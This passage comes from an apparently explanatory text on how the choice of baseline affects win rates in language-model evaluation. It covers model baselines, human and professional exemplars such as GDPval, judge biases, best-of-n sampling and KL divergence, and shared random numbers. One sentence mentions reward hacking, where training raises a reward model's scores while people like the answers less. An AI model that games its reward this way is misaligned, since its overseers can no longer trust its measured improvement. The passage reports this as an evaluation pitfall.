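Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured an agreement of .495 between DeepSeek-V3's all-pairs ranking and the human ranking from Chatbot Arena. Six of the 22 single baselines agreed better with the human ranking, with Qwen3 32B highest at .581. Qwen3 235B was the third-worst baseline by agreement with the all-pairs ranking (.844) but the second-best by agreement with the human ranking (.571). With only 22 models, gaps of this size could be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that comparing all pairs brings a judge closer to human opinion.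 Even a perfect judge of Arena-Hard's answers might not reproduce the human ranking exactly, because Chatbot Arena's visitors write their own prompts.

The choice of baseline matters about as much as the choice of judge. The five judges' all-pairs rankings had τ values between .333 and .514 against the human ranking, a range of .181. With the judge fixed, changing the baseline moved τ by .162 to .295. Evaluators usually choose the judge carefully but accept the benchmark's default baseline.

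### How far rankings move on AlpacaEval

Xu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on AlpacaEval, with 20 models and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. They used each model in turn as the baseline, which gave 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20. On average, 61% of the models had the same position in a given pair of rankings.

This result is compatible with the seemingly better ones on Arena-Hard, because small changes in a ranking can move many models by one place. If four pairs of neighbours swap places in a ranking of 20 models, eight models move and 60% stay where they were, but τ is still .96. *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, reports a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Switching its baseline to Claude Opus 4.1 shifted win rates but left the ranking largely the same. A change of baseline mostly reorders models that were already close, unless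 one of the baselines is extreme.

Xu and colleagues attribute the instability to intransitive preferences. They compared models three at a time and counted the prompts on which the judge's three verdicts were inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo was inconsistent on 4.0% of prompts when the models differed widely in strength and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker judge, was inconsistent on 21% to 23% regardless of the models. These counts treat any preference probability between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and they include cases such as two ties and a win, which small differences in quality can produce when they add up. Without the tie band, the figures for GPT-4 Turbo fall to 0.25% and 2.86%. Cycles among single answers, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, therefore occur but are rare, and differences between prompts could produce some of the instability without them.

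Noise adds to the problem. Xu and colleagues found no circle in the overall model comparisons when GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair twice in each order. With a single call in random order, Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B. Asking the judge to reason before choosing reduced position bias, but for three closely matched models it raised the number of inconsistent prompts, counted without the tie band, from 23 to 47 of 805.

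### What extra comparisons buy

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose a *round-robin*, a tournament in which every model is compared with every other and a Bradley-Terry model turns the results into scores. Without length control, the round-robin raised τ against the human ranking from .632 to .684, which for 20 models means 30 reversed pairs out of 190 instead of 35. With length control, it raised τ from .821 to .863, reducing reversed pairs from 17 to 13. Adding length control while keeping the single baseline helped much more, cutting reversed pairs from 35 to 17, and required no further verdicts. The round-robin needed ten times as many comparisons, so an evaluator with a limited budget should control for length first.

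Xu and colleagues also describe SWIM (Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking), a tournament that needs fewer comparisons than a full round-robin. It first compares a new model with a randomly chosen model from the existing ranking and uses a Bradley-Terry fit to give the new model a provisional score. Each later match compares the new model with the closest-scoring model it has not yet been compared with, and the fit is updated after every match. Adding a model to a leaderboard of M models takes about log₂ M matches, or five for 20 models and ten for 1,000. Without length control, the resulting rankings agreed with the human ranking almost as well as those from the full round-robin. The method works because comparisons between models of similar strength are the most informative.

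For 22 models and 750 prompts, the designs compare as follows, counting each pair of answers once:

| Design | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| One baseline | 16,500 |
| Three baselines | 49,500 |
| SWIM | 56,250 |
| All pairs | 173,250 |

A single mid-ranked baseline gives useful results for little effort when there are many models to compare and they differ widely. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise using existing leaderboards to rule out the strongest and weakest candidates for the baseline, then running a small pilot. In their tests, pilots with ten prompts and as few as three models estimated each baseline's informative share with a correlation above .86 to the true values, and reliably identified the worst baselines. They also ask evaluators to publish the informative share with the results.

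"Mid-ranked" means mid-ranked among the models under test. A group of leading models therefore needs a leading model as its baseline, and needs a new baseline as the group improves. Each replacement requires rerunning the whole leaderboard, because the old win rates no longer apply.

Adding baselines makes a ranking less dependent on any one of them. In a test by Don-Yehiya and colleagues with randomly chosen baselines, the average τ against the all-pairs ranking was .92 with one baseline and rose as they added others. With the strongest model as the only baseline it was .82, so avoiding a bad baseline can matter more than adding a second one. Several baselines are most useful when the models vary so much in strength that any single baseline would be far too strong for some or far too weak for others. If new models also keep arriving, SWIM provides better-matched opponents with a similar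 amount of computation.

Comparing all pairs is worthwhile when there are few models or when the order of close rivals matters. With three models, it takes no more comparisons than testing each one against an outside baseline. It also reveals any cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which can't be detected with a single baseline.

Evaluators who only need to compare two models should compare them directly. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, all prompts are alike and Bradley-Terry holds. By the formula above, a direct comparison needs 617 prompts, with one verdict on each. With a baseline midway between A and B, only half the prompts are informative, so the evaluator needs about 1,230 prompts and, with two verdicts on each, about 2,460 verdicts. With a baseline 3 units stronger, only 9% are informative and the number of prompts rises to about 6,800. A developer testing whether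 a new training method beats an existing one has no reason to collect the extra verdicts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend using one of the two models as the baseline in such cases, and drawing no conclusions about how other models compare with each other.

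## Human exemplars as the baseline in evaluation

A win rate over human work can mean something to people who have never used a language model. An accountancy firm learns little from a policy's 60% win rate over o3-mini unless it knows how good o3-mini is, but the same win rate over experienced accountants directly helps the firm decide whether to use the policy. Evaluators can also reuse a file of human answers from 2020 unchanged, whereas companies alter and retire the models they offer online. And a person's answer need not share the starting model's faults. If the starting model and the policy trained from it both invent sources, a judge comparing them has no reason to mark the policy down for it.

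Despite these advantages, a human exemplar eventually saturates like any other weak baseline, because policies improve while the text stays the same. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) note in *GDPval*, a comparison of models with professionals, that evaluators could then switch to increasingly strong models as the baseline. The win rate would then no longer compare the policy with people. Even before that point, its meaning depends on who wrote the exemplars and who judges them.

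### Which people wrote the exemplars

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues measured their summarisers by how often labellers preferred the models' summaries to those Reddit users had written of their own posts. A 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on human feedback won 61% of the comparisons, while a model ten times that size, trained only to imitate human summaries, won 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter policy trained on feedback won about 65% even after a correction for length, which lowered its win rate by about 5 points.

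The Reddit users' summaries were not a demanding baseline. When labellers graded summaries on a seven-point scale, they gave full marks to 23% of the users' summaries and 45% of those from the larger policy. People who add a line to the end of a post don't expect a labeller to check how faithfully it conveys the whole. The news references were a worse baseline. CNN/DailyMail, a standard dataset, takes its reference summaries from the bullet points that accompany articles on the two sites, and the labellers preferred the first three sentences of the article to these references. A program that copied those sentences would therefore have a win rate above 50% against the human-written references.

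In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, then compared its answers with two sets of human answers. Their best model produced 64 answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. It won 56% of comparisons against answers by the people who had demonstrated how to use the browser for its training, and 69% against the highest-voted Reddit answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these figures imply that the demonstrators would beat the Reddit answers 64% of the time.

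That estimate is rough because the two evaluations differed in more than the baseline. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed the model's citations, hired new graders and gave them minimal instructions. Nakano and colleagues consider the comparison with demonstrators more meaningful because its graders had references for checking facts and detailed criteria to follow, and were less able to recognise the model by its style. The forum's users also want original, simplified explanations, which the researchers did not set out to reward, and many questions there attract only a few low-effort answers. The Reddit baseline still allowed comparison with earlier work, in which another group's best system won against it only 23% of the time.

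Using better writers for the human baseline can change the result of a comparison, as Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) found in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*. They had crowdworkers rate summaries from ten language models along with the references from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, a dataset that uses the bold opening of a BBC article as its summary. Most of the models scored higher than the references. On XSum, the raters found only 37% of the references faithful to the article, compared with 97% of the summaries by Instruct Davinci, an OpenAI model of the time. One reason may be that the dataset removes the bold opening from the article, so facts that appear only there have no support in the remaining text.

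The researchers then paid six freelance writers $4 an article to summarise 100 articles in about 50 words each. Crowdworkers rated a sample of the results on the same scales:

| Summaries | Faithful to the article | Coherence (1 to 5) | Relevance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset references | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |

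The model is far ahead of the references, but in direct comparisons at matched length, annotators preferred its summaries and the freelancers' equally often. This result goes out of date quickly. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) cites research in which model summaries were preferred to freelancers' in up to 84% of comparisons.

Although the overall split was even, annotators differed consistently, with some tending to prefer the model's summaries and others the freelancers'. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One annotator, who had also worked as a writer on the project and paraphrased freely when writing, preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time, even though those summaries copied much more from the articles.

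Human text can also pass its faults on to a model. When Zhang and colleagues put five XSum references into Instruct Davinci's prompt as examples, the share of faithful summaries fell from 97% to 77%. Fine-tuning on such text could have the same effect, and Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned their starting model on summaries from the same Reddit collection as their baseline. Exemplars are a good check on the starting model's faults only if that model has not learned from similar text.

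### Professional work as the baseline

OpenAI's GDPval uses much stronger human work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and its main results come from a public subset of 220. Professionals built each task from their own work and provided the request and the deliverable, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an engineering drawing. They had an average of 14 years' experience, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. The tasks in the public subset took them nearly seven hours on average.

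Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the deliverables without being told who or what had made them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. For each model, Patwardhan and colleagues collected three deliverables per task and had three people grade each one. Graders may still have guessed the source in some cases, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

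When the benchmark launched in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with the experts. In later results, several models passed 50%, and the best won or tied roughly 74%. This measure counts a tie as a full success, so it runs higher than a win rate that counts a tie as half. Two equally good competitors who tied on 10% of tasks would each win or tie 55% of the time, so a model at 50% is still slightly behind the experts.

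The results apply to clearly specified tasks. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse against the experts. Models' win rates were highest on tasks that take a professional under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

Because expert grading is slow and expensive, OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between experts and 50% expected by chance. Agreement was highest for weak models, where it is easy to achieve. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, so a grader that always chose the expert's work would have agreed with the experts on most of them. The grader agreed with the experts less on OpenAI's stronger models, and the researchers link this to evidence that models favour their own answers.

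Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, uses the same 220 tasks for GDPval-AA but compares the models with each other. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a panel of judges picks the better of two deliverables, and the verdicts are converted into Elo ratings, which are Bradley-Terry scores on a different scale. The current version, 2.1, fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 points. New models can keep joining as opponents, so the ratings need not saturate, but they don't show how any model compares with a professional. Version 2 may have been different, since systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* describes human work as the anchor of its scale.

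Even on a scale anchored to people, the gap between two models' scores measures only how those models compare with each other. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on version 2. On the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, Astra would win about 44% of direct comparisons with Sol.

### Whether model judges favour model text

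Most evaluations use a language model as the judge. If these judges prefer model-written text for reasons that people don't share, they will overstate how often models beat humans. In *HREF*, an instruction-following benchmark (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), four judges compared model answers directly with human ones, and all four strongly preferred the models' answers. The researchers think style is the likely cause, but they did not ask people to compare the same pairs, so the judges may have been partly right.

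*AI-AI Bias* (2024) reports that language models favoured model-written product descriptions and scientific abstracts over human-written ones. In the same paper, people who did not know the source chose GPT-4's product descriptions in 59 of 197 comparisons (30%), but chose its abstracts 60% of the time. A judge that always preferred GPT-4's text would therefore disagree with most of the human choices about products and agree with most of those about abstracts. To measure this bias, evaluators need to ask people about the same kind of text.

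*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) offers evidence against a general bias toward model-written text. A judge graded how relevant documents were to a search, first as people had written them and then after a model had rewritten them. The rewritten documents did not get higher grades. The design's strength is that it keeps the content roughly constant. But relevance depends mostly on subject matter, so the same judge might still prefer the rewritten version if asked which was better written.

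Formatting and length probably explain part of the preference where it occurs. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on markdown, the notation that models use for headings, bold text and bullet points. Four chose the answer with markdown 17 to 40 percentage points more often than human readers did, while GPT-4o's choices were close to the readers'. The test had only 30 pairs, so 17 points amount to about five pairs, but a 40-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A policy that formats its answers heavily could gain a large advantage over human exemplars written in plain paragraphs.

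Stiennon and colleagues found a similar problem with length in their reward model. They had labellers improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the model scored the edited version higher. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model scored it higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. Such a model thus gives longer answers an advantage even when people can see that the shorter one is better.

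These biases affect comparisons with people more than comparisons between models. If every policy writes in the style that the judge prefers, all of them gain an advantage over a human exemplar. Their ranking may still be valid, but their win rates no longer support the claim that they beat people. Much of the advantage cancels against a model-written baseline because both answers have it.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by giving both answers the same formatting and matching their lengths. For their comparison with freelancers, Zhang and colleagues wanted 50 words from Instruct Davinci, but it regularly overran, so they asked for 25 and got 50. Judges also should not see who wrote each answer, because *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that the author's name on a text shifted judges' scores for both human and model writing.

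It also helps to check the judge against people on the same kind of comparison, with a large enough sample. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare models' work with that of GDPval's experts, and reports that Gemini agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%). With so few comparisons, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between 55% and 84%.

### Human answers as an aid to the judge

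Although the judges in HREF preferred model text to human text, human answers made them better at comparing two models. Lyu and colleagues collected verdicts from four people on each of 1,752 pairs of answers. Each pair set one of 32 models against Llama 3.1 405B, the benchmark's comparison baseline. The judges then compared the same pairs, with and without a human-written answer in the prompt for reference. The table shows how often each judge matched the most common verdict among three of the four people, averaged over all choices of three:

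| Judge | Without the human answer | With the human answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.8% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.2% | 67.9% |
| Smallest Llama 3.1 model | 58.7% | 56.8% |

The fourth person matched the other three 67.0% of the time, so the best judge agreed with the group about as often as one of its members did. The smallest model may have been too weak to use the extra text. For Llama 3.1 70B, the human answer helped most on questions about a supplied passage (from 64.8% to 73.0%) and on numerical reasoning (from 66.8% to 73.8%), where it can serve as an answer key. On brainstorming, where many different answers are good, agreement fell from 65.3% to 62.5%. With the human answer in the prompt, this judge had almost no length bias, choosing the longer answer only 1.4 percentage points more often than the shorter one.

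When a judge compares the policy's answer with a human one, any dislike of the human answer's style counts in the policy's favor. If the judge instead compares the policy's answer with one from Llama 3.1 405B and uses the human answer only as an aid, that dislike can't directly add to the policy's wins. But the win rate is then against Llama, so it doesn't support any claim about how the policy compares with people.

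The two uses can appear in the same paper. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) includes one prompt that tells GPT-4 to compare two summaries "while referring to the reference (human-written) summary", and another in which the human summary is one of the two being compared. As printed, the second prompt always shows the human summary first, so position bias would also have affected the win rate over humans unless the researchers swapped the order when they ran it.

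### What a win rate over people means

If a policy wins 50% of its comparisons with human exemplars, counting ties as half, the judges chose its answers as often as the human ones on those prompts. Another writer drawn at random from the same group would also average 50%, so in that sense the policy performs like a member of the group. In GDPval the standard may be a little higher because the experts based the tasks on their own work, so a colleague who had only the written request might win less than half of the comparisons with them.

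A 50% win rate does not mean that the policy's outputs are interchangeable with the human writers'. The policy could be much better on half the prompts and much worse on the others, or half the readers could consistently prefer the policy's outputs while the other half consistently prefer the writers'.

If all prompts are alike, an 80% win rate corresponds to a score gap of 1.39 under Bradley-Terry. A human writer with the same score as the policy would beat the people who wrote the exemplars four times out of five. That writer might be exceptional or merely careful, depending on how much the exemplar writers vary and how hard they tried. Evaluators can find out which by comparing people's answers with each other. Without that comparison, an 80% win rate over Reddit users, or even over professionals, does not show that the policy is better than the best people in the field.

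An 80% win rate also doesn't mean that people did better work on the other 20% of prompts. GDPval's experts agreed 71% of the time. If all their disagreements were errors, and each expert erred equally often and independently, each would be right about 82% of the time. A model that did better work on every task would then win only about 82% of its comparisons. This is a rough estimate, since some of the disagreement is surely a matter of taste, but it suggests that 80% could be close to the highest win rate such graders would give.

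A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues had a second set of experts rate the work that GPT-5 had lost with. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% of the ratings the experts preferred GPT-5's work after all. They rated the work bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time, including roughly 3% catastrophic (harmful or dangerously wrong). GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so nearly 2% of all its deliverables would be catastrophic. The researchers give no matching figure for the experts' own work, so it is unclear whether GPT-5's work was more dangerous.

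To estimate what a win rate is worth in practice, Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task unaided if the result is not good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's working time, R the time for review, H the time the professional needs alone, and w the model's win rate. On average R was 109 minutes and H was 404. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the professionals, but with a win rate of 39% it would have made them only 1.12 times as fast. GPT-4o would have slowed them down. At GPT-5's speed, a win rate of 50% would make professionals about 1.3 times as fast, and 80% about 2.1 times. The formula understates the benefit by treating every loss as useless, but it also leaves out the cost of a serious mistake that the reviewer misses.

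## The starting model as the baseline for measuring improvement

The most direct way to find out whether training helped is to compare the trained policy's outputs with those of its starting model. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes the trained policy's win rate in this comparison as the typical measure of success for training on human feedback.

Before training, the policy is identical to the starting model, so its expected win rate against that model is 50% on any prompts and with any judge, as long as ties count as half and the evaluator swaps or randomises the order of the responses. A win rate reliably above 50% therefore means that training improved the policy, and one reliably below 50% means that training made it worse. Zhang and Ranganath trained small models on two datasets under 72 combinations of objective, penalty strength and preference model. Win rates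 over the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%, and 19 of the 72 were below 50%, a few of them by less than the margin of error. Against an outside baseline, a win rate of 42% would not have shown whether training had helped.

The starting model and the trained model have similar styles, at least early in training, so a judge's preference for model-written prose favors both about equally. If the evaluator also uses the same prompts and settings for both, only the training can explain a difference.

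### The win rate as a quantile

Suppose the judge gives every answer a score, always prefers the higher score and never finds two answers equal. An answer's chance of beating a fresh sample from the starting model is then the share of the starting model's answers that score lower. This share is the answer's *quantile*. An answer that is better than 90% of what the starting model writes for that prompt has a quantile of 0.9 and wins 90% of the time. The policy's win rate is the average quantile of its answers:

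win rate = the average of F(x, y) over prompts x and answers y from the policy,

where F(x, y) is the share of the starting model's answers to x that score below y. If ties occur, half the share of equal answers is added. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, call F the calibrated reward.

Balashankar and colleagues show that without ties, the quantiles of the starting model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for any model and judge. They also show that stretching or squeezing the scores without changing their order leaves every quantile the same. The win rate therefore doesn't measure how much the score improved. For example, if the starting model gives almost the same answer every time and training only removes a typo from that answer, the policy can win 100% of its comparisons.

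The same improvement produces a lower win rate when the scores of the starting model's answers vary more. Suppose those scores follow a normal distribution and the policy always scores one unit above their mean. The policy wins 84% of the time if the standard deviation is 1, but only 63% if it is 3.

### Best-of-n sampling

In *best-of-n sampling*, a model writes n answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. If the baseline is one more answer from the same starting model, the chosen answer wins with probability n/(n + 1). This is because each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to score highest, and the chosen answer loses only when the baseline scores highest.

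The best of n samples from the starting model beats a single sample 80% of the time for n = 4 and 98.5% for n = 64, with no training. Conversely, a win rate of w matches the best of w/(1 − w) samples. A trained policy that wins 75% of the time is level with the best of three samples from its starting model, and one that wins 95% of the time is level with the best of 19. The highest win rate in Zhang and Ranganath's experiment, 70.5%, corresponds to between two and three samples. Even when a trained policy wins 80% of the time, its starting model already wrote answers that good in one attempt out of four or five. Training reduces the number of attempts needed to one.

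The formula assumes that a single consistent judge both selects the answers and decides the comparisons. If a reward model selects the answers and people decide the comparisons, the win rate is lower. The reward models that Balashankar and colleagues used as judges matched human choices only about 77% of the time.

Zhang and Ranganath derive a related result for judges whose verdicts vary. A developer draws pairs of answers from the starting model, has the judge pick the winners, and trains the model to imitate them. If the imitation is perfect, the win rate over the starting model is

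0.5 + 2 × the variance of the answers' average chances of winning,

where each answer's chance is against a random answer from the starting model and the variance is averaged over prompts. For a consistent judge without ties, the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a variance of 1/12 and a win rate of 66.7%, the same as for the best of two. If half the answers have a 60% chance and the other half a 40% chance, the variance is only 0.01 and the win rate is 52%. Selection achieves little when the judge likes all the model's answers about equally.

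Ties also lower the win rate, and Beirami and colleagues prove that n/(n + 1) is an upper limit. In their simplest example, the starting model gives a good answer half the time and a bad one otherwise. A policy that always gives the good answer ties with the starting model half the time, and each tie counts as half a win, so its win rate is 75%. More generally, if the starting model gives the best possible answer with probability ε, no policy's win rate can exceed 1 − ε/2. If the starting model answers 90% of factual questions correctly, a policy that never makes a mistake has a win rate of 55%.

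### Win rate and KL divergence

Training can raise the win rate while changing the model in unwanted ways, so researchers often report the win rate with the KL divergence from the starting model. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, derived the policy with the highest win rate at each level of divergence. This policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor proportional to e^(cF), where F is the answer's quantile and c sets how far the policy moves from the starting model. Best-of-n sampling multiplies that probability by nF^(n − 1) instead, and its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table compares the two using their formulas.

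| n | Win rate of best-of-n | KL divergence | Highest possible win rate at that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 | 67.6% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 80.4% |
| 8 | 88.9% | 1.20 | 89.0% |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 98.5% |

Best-of-n is never more than one percentage point below the optimal win rate, so developers can use it to judge a training method. If a policy has a KL divergence of 1.2 from the starting model and beats it only 75% of the time, the method has moved the model further than necessary. Beirami and colleagues prove that ties make the true divergence of best-of-n smaller than the formula gives, so published comparisons that use the formula understate how well best-of-n performs.

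Early gains in win rate require less divergence from the starting model than later ones. Moving from one sample to the best of four adds 30 points and 0.64 of divergence, while moving from the best of four to the best of 64 adds 18.5 points and another 2.5 of divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites experiments in which the reward itself followed a similar pattern, rising roughly with the square root of the divergence for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

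A method can have a higher win rate against the starting model and still make a worse trade between win rate and KL divergence. For example, a developer can keep sampling until an answer reaches the top quarter of the starting model's range, instead of taking a fixed number of samples. By the formulas of Beirami and colleagues, this method takes four samples on average and wins 87.5% of the time, while the best of four wins 80%. But the method's KL divergence from the starting model is 1.39, and the best of seven reaches the same win rate with a divergence of 1.09.

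KL divergence misses some changes that readers would notice at once. Gui and colleagues compared methods for training a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using an existing reward model as the judge. One method, BoNBoN, trained the model to imitate its own best-of-n answers. The others, DPO and IPO, trained it directly on preferred and rejected answers. All of them could reach a win rate of about 85%, but at comparable win rates DPO and IPO nearly doubled the average answer length. The estimated divergence did not reflect this increase, so developers should report length as well.

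### Gains from different starting models

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, trained four models with the same reward and the same 13,000 prompts. They tested each model before and after training on the second version of Arena-Hard, whose baseline is another company's model. The last column below is a rough conversion that treats the scores as plain win rates and assumes the Bradley-Terry model and similar prompts.

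| Starting model | Score before | Score after | Gain in points | Implied win rate over starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.7 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 61% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.7 | 22.0 | 7.3 | 62% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28.3 | 47.8 | 19.5 | 70% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.6 | 38.5 | 7.9 | 59% |

The DeepSeek model gained the fewest points, but its implied win rate over its starting model is slightly higher than that of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which gained more than five times as many. Most of the difference in points comes from saturation at the bottom of the scale. The trained DeepSeek model still scores 4.1, far below the 14.7 of Qwen3-4B before any training, so a 61% win rate over the starting model doesn't show which policy a user should choose.

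A higher win rate doesn't prove that a training method is better. In these figures, one method's win rate ranged from 59% to 70%, depending on the starting model. To compare two methods, researchers should apply both to the same starting model, and preferably compare the resulting policies directly.

It is easy to get a high win rate against a weak starting model. Suppose 40% of the starting model's answers break off in the middle or ignore the requested format, and lose to any complete answer. A model trained to fix only this fault would win those comparisons and half of the others, for a win rate of 70%, although the content of its answers is no better. Gui and colleagues give an example in which a user asked for a list of dirty words and the starting model replied "how about this?", which almost any sensible reply would beat.

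The measured improvement also depends on which model a paper calls the starting model. If a model fine-tuned on demonstrations wins 60% of comparisons against the pretrained model, and the preference-trained policy wins 60% against the fine-tuned model, then under Bradley-Terry the policy should win about 69% against the pretrained model. A paper that reports only the 69% credits preference training with the effect of both stages.

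As training continues, the win rate over the starting model saturates. Going from the best of 64 samples to the best of 128 raises it from 98.5% to 99.2%, a difference of fewer than four verdicts in 500. If the judge is the reward model used in training, the win rate can also be misleading well before it saturates, because reward hacking can raise the reward model's scores while people like the answers less.

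### Decoding settings

The policy's win rate starts at 50% only if both models produce their answers in the same way. If the policy's answer is the best of four samples and the starting model's is a single sample, the win rate starts at 80%.

A reported improvement over the starting model can include gains that don't come from training the policy. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reports that a trained version of Google's Gemma 3 12B is 58% less likely to make false claims than the original. This figure includes the effect of a monitoring system that detects doubtful claims, asks the model to correct them, and inserts the best of 32 corrections into the text. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points come from the trained policy making fewer false claims before any correction. With monitoring and inserted corrections, the original model already makes about 31% fewer false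 claims. The full system makes roughly 40% fewer than that.

Using the same procedure for both models restores the 50% starting point, but the choice of procedure can still change which policy looks better. For example, a steady policy might always give answers at quantile 0.75, while a varied one gives answers at 0.99 half the time and at 0.40 otherwise. With one answer each, the steady policy beats the starting model 75% of the time, and the varied policy beats it 69.5% of the time. If both sides use the best of four, the steady policy gains nothing from extra attempts and wins only when all four of the starting model's answers fall below 0.75, which happens 32% of the time. The varied policy wins 90% of the time because it nearly always has at least one answer at 0.99 among its four.

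Balashankar and colleagues therefore recommend training and testing policies for the procedure used in deployment. When they did this for best-of-four sampling, win rates rose by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarisation compared with the best existing methods. They also considered attackers who repeat a harmful request until one attempt succeeds. The worst of n answers matters in that case, and their method improved the win rate by up to 5%.

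### Sharing random numbers between models

Because a model picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to its probabilities, some of the difference between a policy's outputs and its starting model's is due to chance. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) reduce this chance variation in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* by giving both models the same random numbers. At each step, the sampler adds a random number to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. With shared random numbers, identical models always write identical answers, and similar models often do. The models must share a vocabulary, as a policy and its starting model normally do.

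The effect is easy to calculate for a prompt with one good answer and one bad one. Suppose the starting model gives the good answer 60% of the time and the policy gives it 70% of the time.

| Random numbers | Policy wins | Starting model wins | Ties | Win rate with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 28% | 18% | 54% | 55% |
| Shared | 10% | 0% | 90% | 55% |

Sharing removes the comparisons that the starting model won by luck, along with an equal number of the policy's wins. A result of 10 wins to 0 is also easier to distinguish from chance than one of 28 to 18.

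Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested the effect of sharing random numbers across six Llama models, including an 8-billion-parameter model and three compressed versions of it. Each model answered 500 questions with ten sets of random numbers, and GPT-4o judged the answers. Sharing random numbers increased the number of ties between the original and its 8-bit version by 24%, and between the original and the other two compressed versions by 11% and 15%. It also changed the ranking. With separate random numbers, the original won 38.6% of its comparisons on average and the 8-bit version won 38.3%, too close to rank one above the other. With shared numbers, they won 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original alone ranked first.

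These win rates count only outright wins, so they depend on the number of ties. Corvelo Benz and colleagues also construct an example in which one of three models ranks last when the models use separate random numbers and first when they share them. If a tie counts as half a win, that model ranks first either way. Counting ties this way removes the rankings' dependence on shared random numbers when answers are simply good or bad, but not always when there are more than two levels of quality.

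Shared random numbers are most useful for finding small differences between similar models, such as a policy early in training and its starting model. On benchmarks with correct answers, they reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75%, but the advantage disappears when the models are very different. They also change the meaning of a win rate. Interpreting a win rate as a quantile requires the starting model's answer to be sampled independently of the policy's, so an evaluator who wants that interpretation should use separate random numbers for each model.

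### One policy against two baselines

This invented example compares one policy with both its starting model and a human expert. A consistent judge gives the starting model's answers an average score of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Training raises the average to 1.2 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The expert's answer scores 3 on every prompt.

| | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against the expert |
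|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 0.1% |
| Best of four from the starting model | 80% | 0.5% |
| Trained policy | 80% | 3.6% |

The policy looks much improved when compared with its starting model, but its wins against the expert have risen only from about 1 in 1,000 prompts to 36. A developer can use the comparison with the starting model to judge whether the training worked, but a client who wants to know whether the policy can do the expert's job needs the comparison with the expert.

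A developer deciding whether training was worth the cost needs to know whether it achieved more than extra sampling would have. The win rate against the starting model doesn't show this, because it is 80% both for the trained policy and for the best of four samples from the starting model. When these two are compared directly, the trained policy wins 56% of the time.

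## Human and model text in the data that trains a preference model

The pairs used to train a preference model also compare text from two sources. An inexpensive way to make these pairs is to collect a human exemplar for each prompt, sample an answer from the model, and label the human one better without reading either. But a preference model trained on these pairs learns to tell human text from model text, which only partly overlaps with telling good answers from bad ones.

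### The reward as a ratio of probabilities

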